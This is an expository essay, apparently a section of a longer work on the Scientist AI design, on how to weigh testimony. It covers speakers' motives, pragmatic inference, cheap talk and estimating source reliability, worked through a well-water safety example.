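Well five lies beside an old tannery, so before anyone speaks, its water is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Suppose the utility's staff have a 90 per cent chance of believing the water is safe if it is, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't, because their tests miss some contamination. They always say "safe" when they believe it, but when they believe the water is unsafe, they say so half the time and otherwise say "safe".

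The probability of hearing "safe" is a sum over what the staff might believe:

P(says "safe" | water) = P(says "safe" | believes safe) × P(believes safe | water) + P(says "safe" | believes unsafe) × P(believes unsafe | water)

The probability of the speaker's statement is 1 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95 if the water is safe, and 1 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, about 1.36, so the statement raises the probability that the water is safe only from 0.50 to 0.58.

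The inspector would call unsafe water unsafe 90 per cent of the time and safe water unsafe 10 per cent of the time, so a report of "unsafe" favours unsafe water by 9 to 1. If the two judged the well independently, the combined odds on "safe" are 1.36 ÷ 9, or about 0.15, which is a probability of 0.13.

The same arithmetic gives a probability for each explanation of the leaflet:

| Explanation of the utility's "safe" | After the leaflet | After the inspector's "unsafe" too |
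|---|---|---|
| The water is safe and the staff believe so | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| The water is safe, but the staff believe otherwise and hide it | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The water is unsafe and the staff are mistaken | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The water is unsafe and the staff are hiding it | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The inspector's report therefore changes what we should believe about the utility as well as the water. The probability that the staff said something they didn't believe rises from 0.21 to 0.38, though an honest mistake is still the most likely explanation. In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer would produce the left-hand column and the Predictor would produce the numbers.

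### Statements against interest

Now suppose the utility admits that the water is unsafe. The probability of this admission is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 if the water is safe and 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the probability that the water is unsafe from 0.50 to 0.86. The ratio for the utility's reassurance was only 1.36.

The factor of 0.5, which is how often the staff pass on bad news, appears in both the numerator and denominator of the admission's ratio and cancels. An admission is therefore exactly as strong as evidence as the belief behind it, however secretive the speaker usually is. The ratio for reassurance does depend on how often the staff pass on bad news, and would be 2.25 if they always did and 1 if they never did. So a listener who hears an admission mainly needs to know how competent the speaker is, while a listener who hears reassurance also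 needs to know the motive. American federal courts apply a similar idea in the hearsay exception for statements against interest by people who can't testify.

The cancellation works only if nobody makes a false admission. If the state would pay for a new well once the old one failed, the staff might call the water unsafe one time in five even when they believed it was safe. The ratio would then fall from 6 to about 1.7. So a system has to find out the speaker's interests before it can decide that a statement goes against them.

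### Testimony and miracles

Philosophers have studied the same calculation as a theory of testimony. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), used a simple model in which a witness is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and makes a given report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. Let h be the prior probability of the event, r the probability that the witness is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable witness would make this report. Then:

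P(event | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle. This is sound as a comparison of probabilities. He also held that no testimony for a miracle had ever come close to meeting this condition. Richard Price, who had published Bayes's essay on probability, replied in 1767 that we readily believe newspapers about very improbable events, such as a particular lottery result.

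The formula shows why. Suppose a newspaper has an even chance of being reliable and reports that ticket 7,431 won out of 10,000. An unreliable paper that picked a number at random would print 7,431 once in 10,000 times, so h and a are both 1 in 10,000 and the posterior is 0.50. The report has made it 5,000 times more probable that 7,431 won. Now suppose an equally trustworthy witness says that water from well five cured a blind man, and that this also has a prior of 1 in 10,000. Unreliable people like telling such stories, so suppose a is 1 in 10. The posterior is then only 0.001.

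Hume's scepticism is therefore right about reports that people would be inclined to make anyway, but wrong as a general rule about improbable events. Enough witnesses can also overcome a low prior. Five witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 0.86, provided they didn't copy one another. No number of witnesses can change a prior of exactly zero, and Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give every causal model a positive probability.

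### The rational speech act model

In these examples the probability of each statement was an assumption, but the rational speech act model derives it from the speaker's goals. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested an early form of the model by showing people a few objects and having them bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. The model's listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the object. Its speaker chooses each word that fits the object with probability proportional to 1 ÷ (the number of objects the word fits), and so prefers specific words.

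The researchers asked 206 people to bet on the word a speaker would use and 263 to bet on the object a speaker meant. Another group, told only that the speaker had used an unknown word, supplied the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when predictions of 0 and 100 were left out.

Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give the general form, in which w is a state of the world and u is an utterance:

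- Listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)
- Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u; w))
- Speaker's utility: U(u; w) = log P_Lit(w | u)
- Literal listener: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the most useful utterance. The literal listener takes words at face value, which stops the reasoning from continuing forever.

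In their example there are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. A speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses, but not both, says, "My friend has glasses." Taken literally, this fits two faces equally well. But with α at 1, a speaker whose friend wore both would say "hat" two times in three, because only one face has a hat. The listener therefore assigns a probability of 0.75 to the face with only glasses.

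The same reasoning applies to a leaflet in which a utility says only that the water from well five "meets the legal limit". If the utility had the test results and they were better than that, it would probably have said so. A utility that had never seen the results wouldn't be holding anything back, so a listener should take account of what the speaker knows (Goodman and Stuhlmuller, 2013).

### Kindness, persuasion and lies

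Other kinds of speaker need a different utility. Goodman and Frank mention adding a term for kindness, which makes the speaker polite. A listener who knows this will read praise as partly a courtesy. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) adapts this kind of scene for language models. A friend has baked a cake, the prompt gives the speaker's real opinion in stars, and the model chooses what to say when instructed to either inform or please.

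To model a speaker who wants to persuade, *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) adds a term, weighted by β, that rewards moving the literal listener towards a chosen conclusion. This speaker still mostly tells the truth, because false statements score very badly on the informative term, but misleads by choosing which truths to show. The model predicts that weak evidence from such a speaker should backfire, since a speaker with stronger evidence would have shown it.

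They tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long. A contestant who wanted the judge to think the average was above five inches could reveal one stick. Suppose a contestant who always shows the longest stick shows a six-inch one. Then no stick is longer than that, and if all whole-inch lengths were equally likely, the expected average is about 3.8 inches. Of the 723 participants, 67 per cent expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. On a scale where 50 meant no change of opinion, weak evidence moved this group against the contestant, to 34.7, while the others stayed at 50.1. Both groups saw the same kind of evidence, so the difference in their judgements is good support for the idea that expectations about the speaker produce the effect.

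A speaker who is willing to lie appears in a model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use as a benchmark. Here the speaker cares only about what the listener will do:

Joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a wholly altruistic one. Suppose residents gain 1 by drinking safe water and lose 1 by drinking unsafe water, the utility gains 1 whenever they drink, and both get 0 if they don't. Suppose also that the utility always knows the state of the water. With the parameter for consistency set at 3, the model gives these figures:

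| Benevolence λ | Says "safe" if safe | Says "safe" if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "safe" from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |

Setting benevolence to 0.36 gives the same 0.95 and 0.70 as the earlier calculation, in which the staff were often mistaken. A fairly selfish utility that always knows the truth would issue "safe" leaflets as often as a more candid one with poor tests, so we can't tell from the leaflets alone which kind of utility sent them.

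### Cheap talk and silence

The listener in Oktar's model allows for the speaker's motives, but the speaker expects to be taken literally. In economists' models, each side anticipates the other. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built such a model in 1982 for "cheap talk", meaning statements that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect either side's payoff.

Suppose the purity of the water is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the utility wants residents to act as if it were 0.05 higher than it is. Residents can't trust a precise figure from the utility, because if they subtracted 0.05, the utility would add more. In the most informative equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the utility uses three vague grades, and residents understand that "poor" means 0 to 0.13, "fair" means 0.13 to 0.47 and "good" means 0.47 to 1. If the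 gap between what the two sides want reaches 0.25, the utility's words carry no information.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) makes the same point about speakers' claims about themselves, which are easy to make and carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. If a forum user writes "I'm a chemist" before calling the water safe, the claim adds very little information unless someone can check it.

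Published test results are different because others can verify them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers can then learn from a seller's silence. A seller with the best possible results will publish them, so buyers assume that silent sellers have something worse. The best of the silent sellers then gains by publishing too, and this repeats until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst result.

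The argument assumes that everyone knows the seller has results. Suppose instead that the utility may have tested well five, and that it publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. If the well was initially as likely to be safe as not, silence lowers the probability that it is safe to 0.47 if the chance of a test was 10 per cent, to 0.29 if it was 60 per cent and to 0.05 if it was 95 per cent.

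A contextualized dataset won't show that the utility published nothing unless someone recorded it. In principle, a missing leaflet can still be evidence, because the model must also account for which statements were collected. But the Predictor would have to estimate whether the utility published nothing or the program that collected the documents missed a leaflet.

### Where the inference goes wrong

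Repeating a claim doesn't remove uncertainty about the speaker's motive. Suppose residents think a utility is equally likely to be wholly selfish or wholly altruistic, and a leaflet saying "safe" is 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Treating five such leaflets as independent evidence would give a likelihood ratio of 25, which raises even odds to a probability of 0.96 that the claim is true. But a selfish utility would print all five whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio can't exceed 2 however many leaflets there are. Comparing many of a source's claims with known facts helps to determine its motive, where such facts are available.

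Irony can reverse the direction of the evidence. The forum post about sick children ended "Still 'safe', apparently". Suppose residents would write those words mockingly 10 per cent of the time if the water was unsafe and 2 per cent if it was safe, and sincerely 0.1 per cent of the time if it was unsafe and 1 per cent if it was safe. With both readings included, the post favours "unsafe" by 3.4 to 1. A system that considered only the sincere reading would count it as favouring "safe" by 10 to 1. Goodman and Frank describe extensions of their model in which the listener also infers what the speaker is talking about, which with hyperbole may be only how the speaker feels.

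Fiction normally has a likelihood ratio near 1, because a novelist is about as likely to write "the well was poisoned" whether or not anyone poisoned a real well. The system has to recognize fiction, and some texts mix fact with invention, such as a historical novel whose author spent a year in a town's archives.

Speakers can also exploit the inference. A utility that knows admissions are persuasive might admit that well two tastes of chlorine so that residents trust what it says about well five. A listener could allow for this by reasoning one step further, but people rarely do. According to Goodman and Frank, participants in several experiments did no better than chance on problems that needed deeper reasoning, and in a more complex task only about 15 per cent showed signs of it. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who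 exploit such inferences. A world model will face more of this once people know how it weighs their words, because some will tailor what they write to influence it.

### How well language models do it

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on this ability. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a quantity from an image, then saw another player's answer, either as deliberate advice or as something they had "spied". Like people, both models shifted their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers. When asked to reason step by step, they shifted further towards the other player's answer in every condition, often much further than people did.

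In the second experiment, language models rated how good a product was after a recommendation from one of four characters with one of four incentives. The researchers compared these ratings with those that Oktar's model predicted from each language model's own ratings of trust and incentives. The correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before they answer.

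For the third, they took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. A sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The fit was generally better for shorter segments.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems. The test also measures whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another, so a model could pass it while misjudging both the channel and the product. Even so, the drop is a bad sign for a system that must learn from ordinary web pages, where speakers rarely state their incentives.

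A steady bias in judging motives would do more damage than random error. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares motive ratings by people with those by Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and finds that the models rate motives as less malicious and more virtuous than people do. If a system assumed that the utility's staff passed on bad news 80 per cent of the time when the true figure was 50 per cent, it would put the probability of "safe" after the leaflet at 0.64 instead of the correct 0.58. It would make the same kind of mistake about every self-interested source.

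*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sound absurd although they could be true. When the speaker was a pupil reading the first half from a worksheet, the share of answers accepting the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and by 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, the rises were 6 and 15 points. So most of the models distinguished well between reading aloud and making a claim, which is encouraging for how they might handle quotation and fiction.

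The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were consistent with Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely a speaker was to say the sentence in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which situations a speaker who had said it might be in. The models often accepted situations in which, according to their other answers, the speaker would never have said it. The model families accepted 2 to 34 per cent of such situations without reasoning and 27 to 58 per cent with it. In their reasoning, the models often relied on a remembered rule about this kind of sentence. The Scientist AI objective is meant to penalize such inconsistencies, and ordinary training evidently leaves many of them in place.

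*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model, but does the Bayesian arithmetic outside it. The model proposes a few possible beliefs and goals for a person and estimates how probable each step is, from situation to belief to action. A separate procedure then combines the estimates. The Explainer and the Predictor divide the work in a similar way. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

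AutoToM starts with a simple account of the person and adds mental variables when the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. This suits test questions with one right answer, but with a disputed leaflet it could favour one confident explanation of the utility's motives even when the evidence supports several.

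## Estimating how reliable each source is when sources conflict

The calculations so far assumed how often the utility and the inspector are right. A system that learns from the web has to estimate this for millions of sources, and it can't check most of their claims against known answers. Truth discovery methods estimate the true answers and the reliability of the sources together. Each estimate depends on the other, because we trust a source whose claims are true and believe a claim that trustworthy sources make. The methods resolve this circularity by using how often sources agree.

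### The model of Dawid and Skene

The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when nobody knows a patient's true condition. The model has three sets of unknowns: the true category of each item, the share of items in each category, and the probability that each source gives each answer for each true category. It assumes that the sources make their errors independently, given an item's true category.

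For a set of wells, the formula is the one used for well nine:

P(safe | all verdicts) ∝ share of safe wells × product over sources of P(source's verdict | safe)

The difference is that the error rates now come from the verdicts themselves, through an alternating procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. Guess the probability that each well is safe, for example from the share of sources that call it safe.
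2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate the share of safe wells and each source's error rates. A well with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a safe well and 0.3 of an unsafe one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate each well's probability by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed verdicts at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene called the method a "slow but sure way" to reach the estimates.

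The model keeps a separate error rate for each true category because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Four in five wells are safe and the utility in the first table nearly always reports "safe", so it is right about 82 per cent of them. Yet its report barely changed the probability for well nine.

### Three sources and no answer key

Agreement between sources can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose a region has 1,000 wells, half of them safe. An inspector, a testing company and a volunteer with a home kit each judge every well separately. The inspector is right 90 per cent of the time, the company 80 per cent and the volunteer 60 per cent, whether the well is safe or not. Someone who sees only their verdicts doesn't know these accuracy rates, but can count how often each pair agrees.

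Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for accuracies a1 and a2:

agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

Let b = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for a source that is always right. The formula then simplifies to 2 × agreement − 1 = b1 × b2.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector and company | 0.74 | 0.48 | b1 × b2 |
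| Inspector and volunteer | 0.58 | 0.16 | b1 × b3 |
| Company and volunteer | 0.56 | 0.12 | b2 × b3 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives b1² = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, so b1 is 0.8. Then b2 is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and b3 is 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2. Converting back gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, estimated without an answer key.

Taking these figures into account changes the verdict on some wells. If the company and the volunteer say "safe" and the inspector says "unsafe", a majority vote gives "safe". But the odds on "safe" are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 6 to 9, a probability of 0.40. Across all the wells, the majority would be right 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the inspector alone.

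EM reaches the same answer more slowly. Starting from the majority verdicts, it first estimates accuracies of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. Three rounds later the estimates are 0.86, 0.83 and 0.61, and they take dozens more rounds to get close to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

### The reversed solution and the use of anchors

The equation b1² = 0.64 has another solution, b1 = −0.8, which makes the other two values −0.6 and −0.2 and the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. In this reversed solution, all three sources are wrong more often than right, and every well that is probably safe under the ordinary solution is probably unsafe. Both solutions predict the same frequency for each combination of verdicts, so having the same three sources judge more wells wouldn't help us choose between them.

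The starting accuracies, not the evidence, determine which solution EM finds. If they are above one half, EM finds the ordinary solution. If they are the reversed values, it stays at the reversed solution. If every accuracy starts at exactly 0.5, the estimates never change.

Anchors, here wells tested by the laboratory, help distinguish the ordinary solution from the reversed one. If the laboratory tests one well and the inspector's verdict is correct, that result favours the ordinary solution by 9 to 1, because it had a probability of 0.9 under that solution and 0.1 under the reversed one. If the laboratory tests four wells and the inspector is right about three, the results favour the ordinary solution by 81 to 1. Four anchors are enough here because the reliability estimates come from the agreement rates, and the anchors only have to choose between two solutions.

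Without an anchor, one can assume that most sources do better than chance. Knowing that the inspector alone does better than chance would also be enough, because the three signs reverse together. If the share of safe wells were known to be some other figure, such as 80 per cent, that would help too, because the reversed solution would make it 20 per cent.

An anchor helps only with sources connected to it. Suppose one group of sources judges wells, another writes about medieval trade, and the groups share no sources or questions. Each group then has its own reversed solution, and laboratory results for wells don't rule out the one for medieval trade. A writer who covers both subjects would connect the groups only if reliability on one subject were evidence of reliability on the other.

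Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. If two sources with accuracy 0.6 agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 69 per cent of the time. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they rarely pick the same one by accident, so when they agree they are right 96 per cent of the time. This advantage disappears if most sources that are wrong pick the same wrong answer.

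### When the answer is unique

Leaving aside the reversal, agreement rates determine the accuracies in the example only under certain conditions:

- At least three sources judge the same items.
- Their errors are independent, given the truth. Copying and coordination break this condition.
- Each source does better or worse than guessing. If the volunteer guessed, the volunteer would agree with each of the others half the time, and only b1 × b2 = 0.48 would remain. That fits accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 as well as it fits 0.90 and 0.80.
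- Each source is equally reliable on all the items.

Two sources can be enough to estimate how reliable each is if both judge the same two populations. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980) considers two medical tests applied to the same people. One population supplies three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible pairs of results must add up to 1. There are five unknowns: two error rates for each test and the disease rate. A second population supplies three more figures but adds only one unknown, its disease rate, giving six figures for six unknowns. The method works only if the disease rate differs between the populations and the tests' errors are independent. The equations also have a second solution, with the sick and healthy swapped, which must be ruled out.

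### Telling false claims from omissions

Web sources rarely make a claim about every item. One bookseller may list all three authors of a book and another only the first. TruthFinder, by Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, was an early method for such data. It calculates the probability that at least one of the sources making a claim is right, rates each source by the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps. If three sites with a trust score of 0.5 name the same author, the claim's probability is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Sites that omit that author do not affect this calculation.

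Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, treat an omission as evidence. If a site lists some of a film's directors but not a particular person, their latent truth model counts this as a denial. If the site doesn't list the film at all, it counts as no claim. The model gives each source two rates:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the source includes a true fact.
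- Specificity is the probability that the source leaves out a false one.

The film site IMDb had an estimated sensitivity of 0.91 and specificity of 0.90, while Fandango had 0.50 and 0.99. When Fandango names someone as a film's director, the odds that the person directed it therefore rise by a factor of about 49, but when it omits someone, the odds fall only by half. For IMDb, the odds rise by a factor of about 9 and fall by a factor of about 10. A single accuracy figure would treat Fandango's claims and omissions as equally trustworthy.

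Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 2,420 possible book authors from 879 booksellers and 33,526 possible film directors from 12 sites. They kept only films with conflicting records, then checked the answers by hand for 100 books and 100 films.

| Method | Accuracy on books | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Latent truth model | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority voting | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| TruthFinder | 88.0% | 73.1% |

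TruthFinder accepted every claim as true in both tests, so its accuracy equals the share of claims that were true. The comparison puts TruthFinder at a disadvantage because it is designed to find the most credible of several competing answers, while the tests allowed more than one answer to be true.

The latent truth model also depends on a strong starting assumption. Zhao and colleagues set the expected specificity at 0.99, because otherwise the model "could flip every truth" and still fit the data. For the films, this assumption had the weight of about 10,100 earlier observations of each source, more than the roughly 9,000 claims, including denials, that the average source made. In simulations where the specificity of every source fell to about 0.3, the model's answers were close to random.

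### Google's test on 2.8 billion facts

At web scale, a program has to extract claims from pages before anyone can weigh them, and it can introduce its own mistakes. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used 16 such programs at Google to extract 2.8 billion claims from more than two billion web pages. Each claim had three parts, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. Earlier work had found that extraction mistakes were far more common than mistakes on the pages, so a method that didn't separate the two would rate accurate sites as unreliable.

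They illustrate this with eight pages. Four give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't give it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages. If every combination of program and page counts as a source, the USA and Kenya get twelve votes each. The improved model first estimates what each page states, giving more weight to the better programs, and then estimates which statement is true. With each page's accuracy set at 0.6, it gives the USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004.

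This produced a trust score for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues had no correct scores to compare these with, so they checked a sample by hand. Of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, 85 met all four criteria: at least nine in ten sampled facts had to be correct, correctly extracted, relevant to the site's subject and not trivial. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score (a measure of how well linked a page is) above 0.5. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent for PageRank, but all 15 had trust scores in the bottom half.

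By default, each source started with an accuracy of 0.8, which assumes that sources usually beat chance. Another version anchored the starting accuracies by comparing each site's facts with Freebase, a large public database. This cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054, but the test answers also came largely from Freebase, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the answers in advance. The comparison could also mislabel true facts. When Freebase listed a different value for the same question, the procedure marked the extracted fact as false, even though a question like "who are her children?" can have several true answers.

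### Too few claims and uneven reliability

Most sources supply few facts, which makes their accuracy hard to estimate. In the Google data, 74 per cent of web pages supplied fewer than five. In the three-source example, with 50 wells instead of 1,000, we would expect the pairs to agree on 37, 29 and 28 wells. If the company and the volunteer agreed on 26 instead of 28, which could easily happen by chance, b1² would be 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04 = 1.92, giving the inspector an impossible accuracy of 119 per cent. Even with 1,000 wells, the estimate of the inspector's accuracy would typically be off by about five percentage points, mainly because the volunteer is a weak point of comparison.

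When a page had fewer than five facts, Dong and colleagues pooled it with other pages on the same site. Without the Freebase starting values, pooling reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.090. With them, it slightly increased the error, from 0.054 to 0.059, because good starting values help most when the sources are small and separate. Pooling helps in scoring a new page on a familiar site, but it gives an accurate page on an inaccurate site a worse score than it deserves.

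The opposite problem arises when a source is good on one subject and poor on another. Suppose the inspector, the company and the volunteer are each right 90 per cent of the time about lead and 60 per cent about bacteria, with half their claims on each. Their average accuracy is 0.75. If we ignore the subject and estimate accuracy from agreement rates, we get 0.79, because the sources agree so often about lead. We would then treat each claim about bacteria as evidence of 3.8 to 1, when the correct figure is 1.5 to 1.

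Zhao and colleagues estimate reliability separately for each type of fact, since a bookseller may be accurate about authors but careless about publishers. They also suggest grouping items, in case a film site is better on horror than on drama. Each division leaves fewer claims to estimate from. Easy claims can also earn a site a high score without showing that it is reliable about harder ones. In the hand check, 12 of the 100 sites failed because their facts were too trivial, as when a site about Hindi films states that the films are in Hindi.

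No method is best on all data, so Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues combined several in their tool for checking claims on the web. It's also hard to find out which method is best for a given dataset. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve methods and found that testing them against a small set of known answers biases the comparison.

### Use with retrieved documents and language models

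A language model that searches the web before answering also encounters conflicting sources. It may retrieve five documents from sites it has never compared, which is far too few to estimate each site's reliability, so the estimates have to come from earlier questions. Zhao and colleagues tried this by estimating reliability on all their data except the hand-checked books and films, then applying the fixed rates to those. Accuracy was 99.5 per cent on books and 89.7 per cent on films, about the same as when they estimated everything together. Applying fixed rates is also fast, since it needs only one pass of Bayes' rule. The calculation can be done outside the language model, which is useful because some models respond poorly when told how reliable a source is.

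One could also treat several language models as the sources, like the inspector and the company, and estimate their accuracies from how often they agree. The weak point is the assumption that the models err independently, because developers train them on much of the same text.

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, the Predictor would have to learn how reliable the utility is as part of explaining its leaflets, since there is no separate step for scoring sources. The Explainer could put this in words, for example by proposing that "the utility's leaflets are usually wrong about contaminated wells". This would allow finer distinctions than one score per site. The system could initially judge an unfamiliar utility by how reliable other utilities have been, and it could still place little trust in what a utility says about bacteria even if that utility is careful about lead.

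The reversed solution is still a problem for this design. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favour facts over imitation partly because one fact can explain what many sources say. In the three-source example, however, the reversed state of each well explains the three verdicts just as well and just as simply. The model has to rule out the reversed solution using the prior or links to other records. If water from wells the sources call unsafe is followed by more hospital admissions, those wells probably are unsafe. That inference requires admission records that don't come from people repeating the verdicts, and independent reason to think contaminated water makes people ill.

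## Recovering the truth when many sources share an error

A method that learns how reliable sources are from how much they agree assumes that they make their errors independently. Copying, shared misconceptions and organised campaigns all break that assumption. If forty residents repeat one rumour about a well, for example, the method will rate them highly because they agree.

### Ten sources that agree

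Suppose ten sources all call a well safe, each source is right 70 per cent of the time, and the prior probability that the well is safe is 0.5. If the sources judged it independently, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, about 4,800, and the probability that the well is safe is 0.9998. If nine of them copied the tenth, there is only one judgement, and the probability is 0.70.

Usually nobody knows whether they copied. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that they did:

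- P(all say "safe" | safe) = 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.095
- P(all say "safe" | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.030

The ratio is 3.2, and the probability that the well is safe is 0.76. A small chance of copying matters this much because copies always agree, whereas ten independent sources of this quality would all say "safe" only about 3 per cent of the time even if the well were safe. The ten sources' agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 10 to 80 per cent.

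| Sources that all say "safe" | Probability of "safe" if independent | With a 10% chance that all copied one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.76 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.70 |

In the right-hand column, each source beyond the fourth lowers the probability, because such complete agreement looks more and more like copying.

Sources can also be partly dependent. When they give estimates, such as a lead level, and we take the average, n sources are worth this many independent ones:

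effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between any two sources' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A thousand sources with r = 0.1 count as about ten independent ones, and adding more sources can't raise that number above 1 ÷ r.

The formula works poorly when all the sources agree. With a 10 per cent chance of copying, the ten sources in the example also have r = 0.1, so they would count as 5.3 independent sources. Five independent sources that agreed would give a probability of 0.99, but the correct figure is 0.76. So a system has to know why errors correlate as well as how strongly.

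### Finding copies by their mistakes

Two sources that make the same unusual mistake probably have a common origin, whereas two correct sources will agree whether or not one copied the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) turn this into a method in *Data Fusion*. For a pair of sources, they compare the probability of the agreements and disagreements if the sources worked independently with the probability if one copied a share c of its values from the other.

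For example, take two sources that are each right 80 per cent of the time, a copier that copies 80 per cent of its values, and questions with ten equally likely wrong answers:

- A shared true answer favours copying by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 + 0.2, or 1.2 to 1.
- A shared false answer favours copying by 0.8 × 10 ÷ 0.2 + 0.2, or about 40 to 1.
- A disagreement favours independence by 5 to 1.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example with 50 possible wrong answers and sources that are usually wrong. In that example, a single shared value that is almost certainly false favours copying by about 49 to 1. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so in the example above a shared mistake about whether a well is safe would favour copying by only 4 to 1. An identical wrong lead reading would be much stronger evidence of copying.

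*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires knowing who copied whom. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate source accuracy, copying and the true answers in turn, and repeat. They allow for copying from the first round, because otherwise a source with many copies wins the early votes, its mistakes count as true, and the copying becomes hard to detect. When the method suspects copying, it reduces the copier's vote. If the probability of copying is 0.9 and c, the probability that a copier copied any given answer, is 0.8, the vote counts as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of a vote.

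They tested this on 24,364 listings of book authors from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting found the right authors for 71 per cent of the books. Allowing for accuracy alone raised this to 79 per cent, allowing for copying alone to 83 per cent, and allowing for both to 87 per cent. The shops that others probably copied most often were large but not especially accurate. A vote among the ten most copied shops was right for only 58 per cent of the books.

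Looking for shared mistakes can reveal copying only if the copied source makes mistakes. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this method becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source. It also notes that copying isn't always direct, since several sources may copy from one that isn't in the data, or copy through intermediaries.

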